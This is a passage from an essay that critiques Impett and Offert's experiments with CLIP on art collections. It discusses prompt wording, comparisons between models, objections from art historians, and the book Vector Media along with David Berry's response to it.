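The first part is the same for every image and shifts the whole cloud up or down. Only the second part depends on the individual picture. Subtracting the averages therefore doesn't change the order of the gaps, and Lefebvre's *Odalisque* would remain further toward "nude" than Hodler's *Day*. But an image near the line, possibly the Aphrodite, could change sides. The Paris heat map is safer in this respect because it compares images on a single phrase, so a constant shift wouldn't change their order.

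### Wording and other models

Each result also depends on the exact words used. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) measures how much small edits to a query change CLIP's image rankings. Relative to how far an edit moves the text vector, trivial changes such as punctuation and letter case affect the rankings most. Swapping close synonyms can also change the result. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, a system that used CLIP scores to pick out a region of an image chose different regions for "a person" and "a human" in 17 percent of images. Small changes in the scores were enough to put another region first. The broad contrast between central Paris and its edge would probably remain if the queries were reworded, but the small gaps in the naked/nude plot could change more easily.

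2D CLIP also used the bare words, whereas CLIP-MAP put the city's name into a phrase. *DEFTS* (2026) compares bare category names with phrases such as "a photo of a [name]" and finds that better phrasing steadily improves CLIP's accuracy. "Nude" poses a further problem because it can also be a noun. Artists and museums use it in titles such as *Reclining Nude* and *Seated Nude*, while hardly anyone titles a painting *Reclining Naked*. CLIP may therefore place reclining and seated women above the line because their captions so often contain the noun. That would still be a finding about culture, but it would concern how museums name pictures rather than the male gaze. Comparing "a nude woman" with "a naked woman", and "a nude man" with "a naked man", would keep the grammar equal and help separate the two explanations.

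Switching models could change the results more than rewording the prompts. Boisnard (2026), in *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, takes up Impett and Offert's question with 301 artworks and three models: OpenAI's CLIP, an open version trained on LAION data, and Google's SigLIP. Boisnard subtracts one text vector from another and sorts the artworks along the difference. This is the same operation as reading the gap in 2D CLIP. On a scale from "apolitical neutral" to "political engaged", SigLIP put 59.4 percent of the works on the political side, OpenAI's CLIP 33.3 percent and the LAION model 4 percent. On another scale, from buildings and landscapes to human bodies and faces, SigLIP put 6.9 percent on the human side, compared with 59.7 percent for OpenAI's CLIP. The works that SigLIP scored highest as bodies were academic or naturalistic nudes, while distorted figures by Schiele and Bacon scored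 low.

These percentages have the same weakness as the naked/nude diagonal. They apparently count the works on either side of zero, so a constant shift in the scores can move nearly a whole collection across it. OpenAI's CLIP put 97.7 percent of the artworks on the bright side of a scale from dark to bright, which is hard to believe of five centuries of art. Differences in how the models rank the works are better evidence. SigLIP ranked paintings by Rembrandt, La Tour and Vermeer as the darkest, whereas OpenAI's CLIP ranked Joseph Kosuth's neon works among the brightest, although the photographs show them against black. Boisnard thinks CLIP associated the word "neon" with light. Kosuth's neon works often spell out words, so CLIP may also have responded to the text.

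Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) included more of the missing controls in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*. They used photographs of ten women, each taken with the same expressions in a black shirt and in a black bra, so that clothing was the main difference. For each emotion, they wrote six descriptions with the emotion word ("angry person", "angry woman") and six without it, then put each into five phrasings, which gave 30 texts in each set. They repeated the test on nine models and calculated the effect size, which is the difference between the clothed and partly clothed photographs in standard deviations, and its statistical significance.

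Seven of the nine models associated strongly expressed anger significantly more with the clothed photographs, with effects between 0.70 and 1.37. One of OpenAI's larger models showed no significant effect. For strong happiness, the same model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction (−1.08), while a model trained on LAION data showed an effect of +1.26. A researcher who used only one of these models could have reported its result as a fact about CLIP. The naked/nude plot could have the same problem, because it uses a single model and a single collection.

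Impett and Offert raise several of these problems themselves. They ask how typical their results are and how much they depend on the Art Institute's collection. They also ask whether one could study CLIP's ideas of gender by comparing texts with texts and images with images. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) suggests that these two comparisons may give different results. In a test of the association between gender and science, CLIP's text vectors showed a large, significant effect, while its image vectors showed a small, non-significant effect in the opposite direction.

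Impett and Offert also ask what part pornography played in shaping CLIP, and how anyone could tell without the training data. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues offer one way to start in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024). They worked backwards from a phrase to an image that CLIP would match with it, and sometimes got sexual images even from "a beautiful landscape". Doing the same with "naked" and "nude" might reveal a difference that the Art Institute's pictures cannot show.

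Impett and Offert have a good answer to most criticisms of accuracy. They call the experiments "mere suggestions for potential directions" and write that nobody should expect CLIP to measure a concept accurately or fairly, since its distortions are what they want to study. A wrong placement of Hodler's *Day* is therefore useful evidence. But this answer doesn't cover results that might disappear with a different phrasing or a shifted axis, because these would be accidents of one plot and not lasting features of the model. Calling something a distortion also requires a standard, and for the nude they mainly rely on Clark, whose view Berger and Nead dispute. Asking a group of art historians to sort the same 1,000 images would give them a better standard. Some of the other checks need very little work, since 2D CLIP runs in an ordinary browser and lets researchers load their own collections.

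## Objections, reception and later work

No full-length review or rebuttal of the essay seems to have appeared. Boisnard's comparison of three models, which starts from Impett and Offert's question, comes closest to an outside test. Schneider and Bell apply a similar idea of entanglement to dating, but their work is not fully independent because Bell built imgs.ai with Offert. The strongest objections predate the essay, and Impett and Offert cite the people who made them.

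### Objections that came first

In *Art History and AI*, Drimmer and Nygren (2023) propose ten axioms for anyone who wants to use AI on works of art. Sonja Drimmer is a medievalist, and Christopher Nygren works on the Italian Renaissance. Nygren knows the methods he warns about because he led the Morelli Machine, a 2017–2019 project on whether computers could help attribute old master paintings.

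Their best argument is that computer scientists value findings that extend what machines can do, but such a finding "means little to the field of art history". They also hold that analyzing image files can support claims only about the files, and they cite an earlier article by Offert and Bell. Finally, they expect AI to reinforce old hierarchies, because most public data concern a narrow band of European centers and subjects. They admit that this would favor their own two fields. They want researchers to ask whether a sample comes mainly from major museums in Europe and North America. The essay's museum searches use such a sample, since the collections are in New York, Amsterdam and Chicago.

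Impett and Offert share Drimmer and Nygren's worry about the canon but disagree with them about what to do. Drimmer and Nygren want to slow the adoption of AI until the discipline has guidelines. Impett and Offert think museums and archives are adopting CLIP anyway, so someone should study what it does to the pictures.

Amanda Wasielewski argues in *Computational Formalism* (2023) that computer vision revives formalism, the study of art through visible features such as line, color and composition. Art historians spent decades adding what formalism left out, including patrons, politics and the lives of the people who looked at the work. A program that sorts paintings by appearance brings back the old questions of style and attribution without the later criticism. Drimmer and Nygren quote a similar complaint by Emily Spratt that algorithms encourage scholars to interpret images by their formal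 properties at the expense of social history.

Wasielewski's charge of formalism fits object recognition better than CLIP, which learned from captions as well as pictures. But Impett and Offert believe CLIP found Hamilton's print by its composition. If so, the search was a formalist exercise and the criticism applies. The criticism would not apply if CLIP found the print through a learned title, but then their claim about composition would be wrong.

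Thomas Smits and Melvin Wevers are more optimistic. In *A Multimodal Turn in Digital Humanities* (2023), they treat CLIP mainly as a tool for exploring and enriching historical collections, though they say users should keep its biases in mind. Impett and Offert cite their searches of magic lantern slides, the glass pictures that lecturers and showmen projected before cinema.

### Does better retrieval change how artworks are understood?

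The case for treating CLIP as a tool is stronger than Impett and Offert allow. Suppose a scholar uses it to search thousands of uncatalogued slides for shipwrecks and checks every result by eye. Once she has confirmed that a slide shows a shipwreck, it no longer matters how CLIP found it. Scholars already follow archivists' tips in the same way, without studying how the archivists arrived at them.

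Checking the results removes false hits, but it can't recover the slides that the search missed. If the collection had 100 shipwrecks from the 1880s and 100 from the 1900s, CLIP might find 20 of the earlier ones and 60 of the later ones, perhaps because the later slides look more like modern photographs. The scholar might then conclude that the subject had become three times as common, when it was equally common in both decades. So whether she needs to study the model depends on her claim. She can safely report a slide nobody had noticed, but to claim that a subject became popular, she has to account for the slides the search missed. Even then, she could estimate their number by looking through a random sample of the slides the search did not return, without any theory of CLIP's visual culture.

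Impett and Offert answer that CLIP does more than speed up old searches, because it lets a scholar look for "rhythm" or for a play on representation, which no catalogue lists. They concede that such a search still starts from words. Citing the art historian Michael Baxandall, they note that language describes some visual qualities, such as geometry, much better than others, such as texture.

A new kind of search may not improve understanding of the objects. Drimmer and Nygren suggest a useful standard in discussing lost works such as Donatello's high altar in Padua, whose original appearance specialists have debated for decades and cannot check. They say computer reconstructions are convincing when they help a specialist see the documentary evidence in a new way. The match between Rothko and Renaissance silk would meet that standard if a textile historian used it to explain something about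 how weavers made velvet or how owners displayed it, and other textile historians found the explanation convincing. Impett and Offert have no such case. Impett wrote in *The Art Bulletin* that the "small trickle" of work joining machine vision to art history has struggled to affect the rest of the discipline.

The essay's one example of numbers used to make a clear point about a museum dates from 1989. The Guerrilla Girls, a group of feminist artists, printed a poster stating that women made up less than 5 percent of the artists in the Metropolitan Museum's modern art sections, while 85 percent of the nudes were female. Anyone could check the figures by walking through the galleries.

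### Can findings about a collection be separated from findings about the model?

Impett and Offert write that "we can never quite isolate the neural network from the object of study". Their examples are a weak basis for so general a statement. Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) later warned in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* that humanities research on AI commonly overestimates how much individual samples can explain, a criticism that applies to the Hamilton print and the headless Aphrodite.

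Comparing several models on several collections would show how far the two can be separated. Let d_mc be some measurement with model m on collection c, such as how much further toward "nude" the unclothed women fall than the unclothed men. It can be written as

d_mc = μ + α_m + β_c + γ_mc,

where μ is the overall average, α_m is the part due to the model, β_c is the part due to the collection, and γ_mc is whatever depends on the particular combination.

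Suppose that model A gives a difference between women and men of 0.8 for Chicago and 0.5 for Amsterdam, while model B gives 0.6 and 0.3. The sizes differ, but both models put Chicago 0.3 above Amsterdam. Here γ is zero, and a historian could reasonably start to treat the gap between the museums as a fact about the museums. Now suppose that model B gives 0.3 for Chicago and 0.6 for Amsterdam. The order is reversed, so any claim about how the museums compare has to name the model. If the strong version of the entanglement thesis is right, cases of the second kind should be common.

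The existing studies cover only part of this design. Boisnard's three models ranked the same 301 artworks differently, which shows that the choice of model matters a great deal, but a single set of artworks can't show which results would hold across collections. Wolfe and colleagues found that seven of their nine models agreed about anger and clothing, so some patterns persist across models. But models may agree because they learned the same bias from the internet, and people would have to label a sample of the pictures by hand to find out. "Never quite" is therefore literally right, but the model's effect can be measured and probably varies a lot from one question to the next.

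### Has the field become the study of AI instead of art?

Impett and Offert accept part of this charge. They write that models "are our responsibility now", and they want digital art history to borrow from media studies, which has ways of talking about technical systems, and from computational literary studies, where scholars have worked with language models for longer. They think art historians are well prepared because they already know how much a verbal description of a picture leaves out.

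The objection is strongest against Impett and Offert's own experiments. The Paris map contains no art. The naked/nude plot does lead to the observation that unclothed men appear in the Art Institute only beside women or in sculpture, but a patient reader of the catalogue could have noticed this without CLIP. The other results are mostly about the model. On Drimmer and Nygren's view of what counts as a finding, the fact that CLIP classifies Hodler's *Day* as naked adds nothing to the study of Hodler.

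Impett and Offert could reply that art historians already study photography, advertising and other images outside the museum, and that they should also study software that ranks pictures for millions of people. This is a good reason to study the software, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know more about Hodler.

Impett's later work goes further in this direction. The title of his *Art Bulletin* article, "Digital Art History as Critical AI", presents the field as a branch of AI criticism. In the article, he describes the past decade of machine vision as a change in the relationship between digital images and information, or between some kinds of seeing and knowing. That gives art historians a reason to study the technology, though he admits it has done little for their discipline so far. In *Machine Visual Culture*, Impett describes a research group at the Bibliotheca Hertziana in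 Rome that places AI within the history of art and examines the cultural assumptions that neural networks encode.

Other scholars still use the technology to study artists. Brown's *Artificial Intelligence and Art History* brings both kinds of work together. In his chapter, Impett calls for an "iconology of AI" and includes plots from 2D CLIP and an example of *Nachleben*, the afterlife of older images in later ones, inside a neural network. In the same volume, Manas Mehta, Elizabeth Mansfield and colleagues adapt image-generating software to produce counterfactual pictures for John Constable and Rosa Bonheur. Whether Constable specialists use those results would be better evidence about the state of the field than any statement of its aims.

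### Newer and closed models

Impett and Offert chose CLIP to represent multimodal models in general. CLIP returns a score, while the systems that most people use in late 2026 answer questions about a picture in sentences. The essay's remark that CLIP cannot explain any of its concepts doesn't apply to these systems, which can produce a fluent paragraph on the gazes in *Las Meninas*.

But such a paragraph is weak evidence that the system has worked anything out from the picture. *Las Meninas* is among the most discussed paintings in the world, and Michel Foucault devoted the opening of *The Order of Things* to it. A system that has learned from this commentary may only need to recognize the painting to repeat what others have written about it. The Hamilton print raised the same problem, but with a caption instead of whole books. New drawings that no one has written about would still be the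 right test.

Caution is also needed because small changes in a query's wording can change CLIP's rankings. A newer system's fluent answers don't show that it is less sensitive to wording, so art historians should ask it the same question several times, in different words, before relying on its answers.

Access is a bigger obstacle, because nobody outside the company that runs a closed system can make a plot of it like the one of "naked" and "nude". In his 2025 report on closed models, Impett argues that AI models form their own "optical strata". The phrase recalls Heinrich Wölfflin, who believed that seeing has a history and that art historians should uncover its optical strata. Wölfflin is also the best-known formalist in the discipline, so the allusion gives Wasielewski's argument some unexpected support.

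One workaround is to show a closed system two pictures at a time and ask which is more "nude". Enough of these choices would produce a ranking without any vectors. A thousand pictures make 499,500 possible pairs, but a well-chosen fraction of them would be enough. The ranking would show which pictures the system picks as more "nude", but not how it represents them internally.

Another is to study models whose makers publish the trained network. Berry (2026), in *The Vector Medium*, points out that this openness is limited, because Meta and DeepSeek have released the weights of some models, the numbers that training produces, while companies keep the training data and the means of making such models. CLIP was open in the same limited sense, so Impett and Offert's method still works on these models, but it can't show what a closed model has learned. Their broader claim, that a result depends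 on both the pictures and the model, applies to every system, including those they cannot examine.

### Vector Media

The University of Minnesota Press published Impett and Offert's short book *Vector Media* on April 28, 2026 (University of Cambridge, 2026). Drucker wrote its introduction, "Modeling Visual Dimensions: Critical Concepts and Intellectual Traditions". The introduction's title does not indicate whether she thinks a digital art history now exists, and scholars often introduce books they only partly agree with, so her contribution should not be read as a response to the essay.

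In the essay, Impett and Offert turned from criticizing datasets to criticizing one trained model. Their book *Vector Media* examines a practice that many models share, turning everything into vectors, and argues that bias lies in the logic of representation as well as in what a model represents. In a conference talk based on the book, they say that ImageNet treats the world as a collection of single, factory-made consumer goods (Impett and Offert 2025). Adding photographs from more countries would make the collection more varied, but its items would still be separate. The same reasoning applies to CLIP. More African art in its training data would change which pictures lie near the word "sculpture", but each work would still become one list of numbers placed by its caption.

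According to a lecture abstract from AI Forensics, the research project Offert led, a model's ideology often shows in how it organizes information internally rather than in the images it generates or even in its training data. This fits the earlier experiments fairly well, since 2D CLIP plots similarities between embeddings and doesn't generate images.

The book's main new term is "neural exchange value", the value that a cultural object gains by becoming a vector that can be compared with any other. The term is modelled on Karl Marx's account of commodities, in which a market can treat a coat and twenty yards of linen as equal by setting aside their different uses and comparing them on one scale. CLIP turns a Velázquez, a caption and a photograph of a parking lot into lists of numbers of the same length, and can compare any two of them.

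Impett and Offert also found that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, cited Marx in his 1977 doctoral thesis, as Berry reports from the book in *Real Abstraction Without Exchange*. Hinton wanted a program to choose between competing interpretations of a visual scene, which required a common measure. He compared this measure to the common essence that Marx thought goods must share to have prices, and proposed using probability.

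The discovery is striking, but it doesn't show that today's embeddings descend from Marx. Hinton was comparing hypotheses about a scene, whereas embeddings are used to compare cultural objects. CLIP's training does turn similarities into probabilities, which is some continuity, but engineers can use probability without any influence from Marx. The analogy with price is also loose, because a coat has one price at a given moment, while a picture in CLIP has a different score for every phrase. The analogy works best for a single search, which ranks all the museum's pictures on one scale.

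### Berry on incompatible embedding spaces

David Berry, who wrote *The Philosophy of Software* (2011), responded before the book came out. Impett and Offert had sent him a copy after reading his article on vectors. In March 2026 Berry praised their history of embedding and called the connection between Hinton and Marx a remarkable discovery. In his own diagnosis, which is close to theirs, digital files gave photographs and recordings a common code but left them recognizable as such, whereas an embedding keeps only an item's position relative to others. He suggests that "Hegelian freedom" and "Marxian freedom" would be placed near each other because they share a topic, although the philosophies conflict. Clark's and Berger's accounts of the nude would probably be placed close together for the same reason.

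Impett and Offert note that the embedding spaces of different foundation models are incompatible, so the same concept has different coordinates in each. Berry disagrees with them about what follows from this. He argues that there is still only one vector medium, rather than several competing ones, because all the models rely on the same operations, just as JPEG and PNG are both digital. He blames the incompatibility on the economics of the industry and thinks it makes matters worse, since there may be no common space in which anyone could judge between two models.

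The comparison with file formats is weaker than it looks. Software can convert a JPEG to a PNG because it can turn both back into pixels, but Berry himself says nobody can reconstruct the original from an embedding.

His pessimism about comparing models also goes too far, because different coordinates can encode the same content. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which changes every coordinate but leaves the similarity at 0.6. Two models could therefore store all their concepts in different places and still produce the same similarities between pictures. A researcher can test this without a common space by giving both models the same pictures and comparing the rankings, as Boisnard did.
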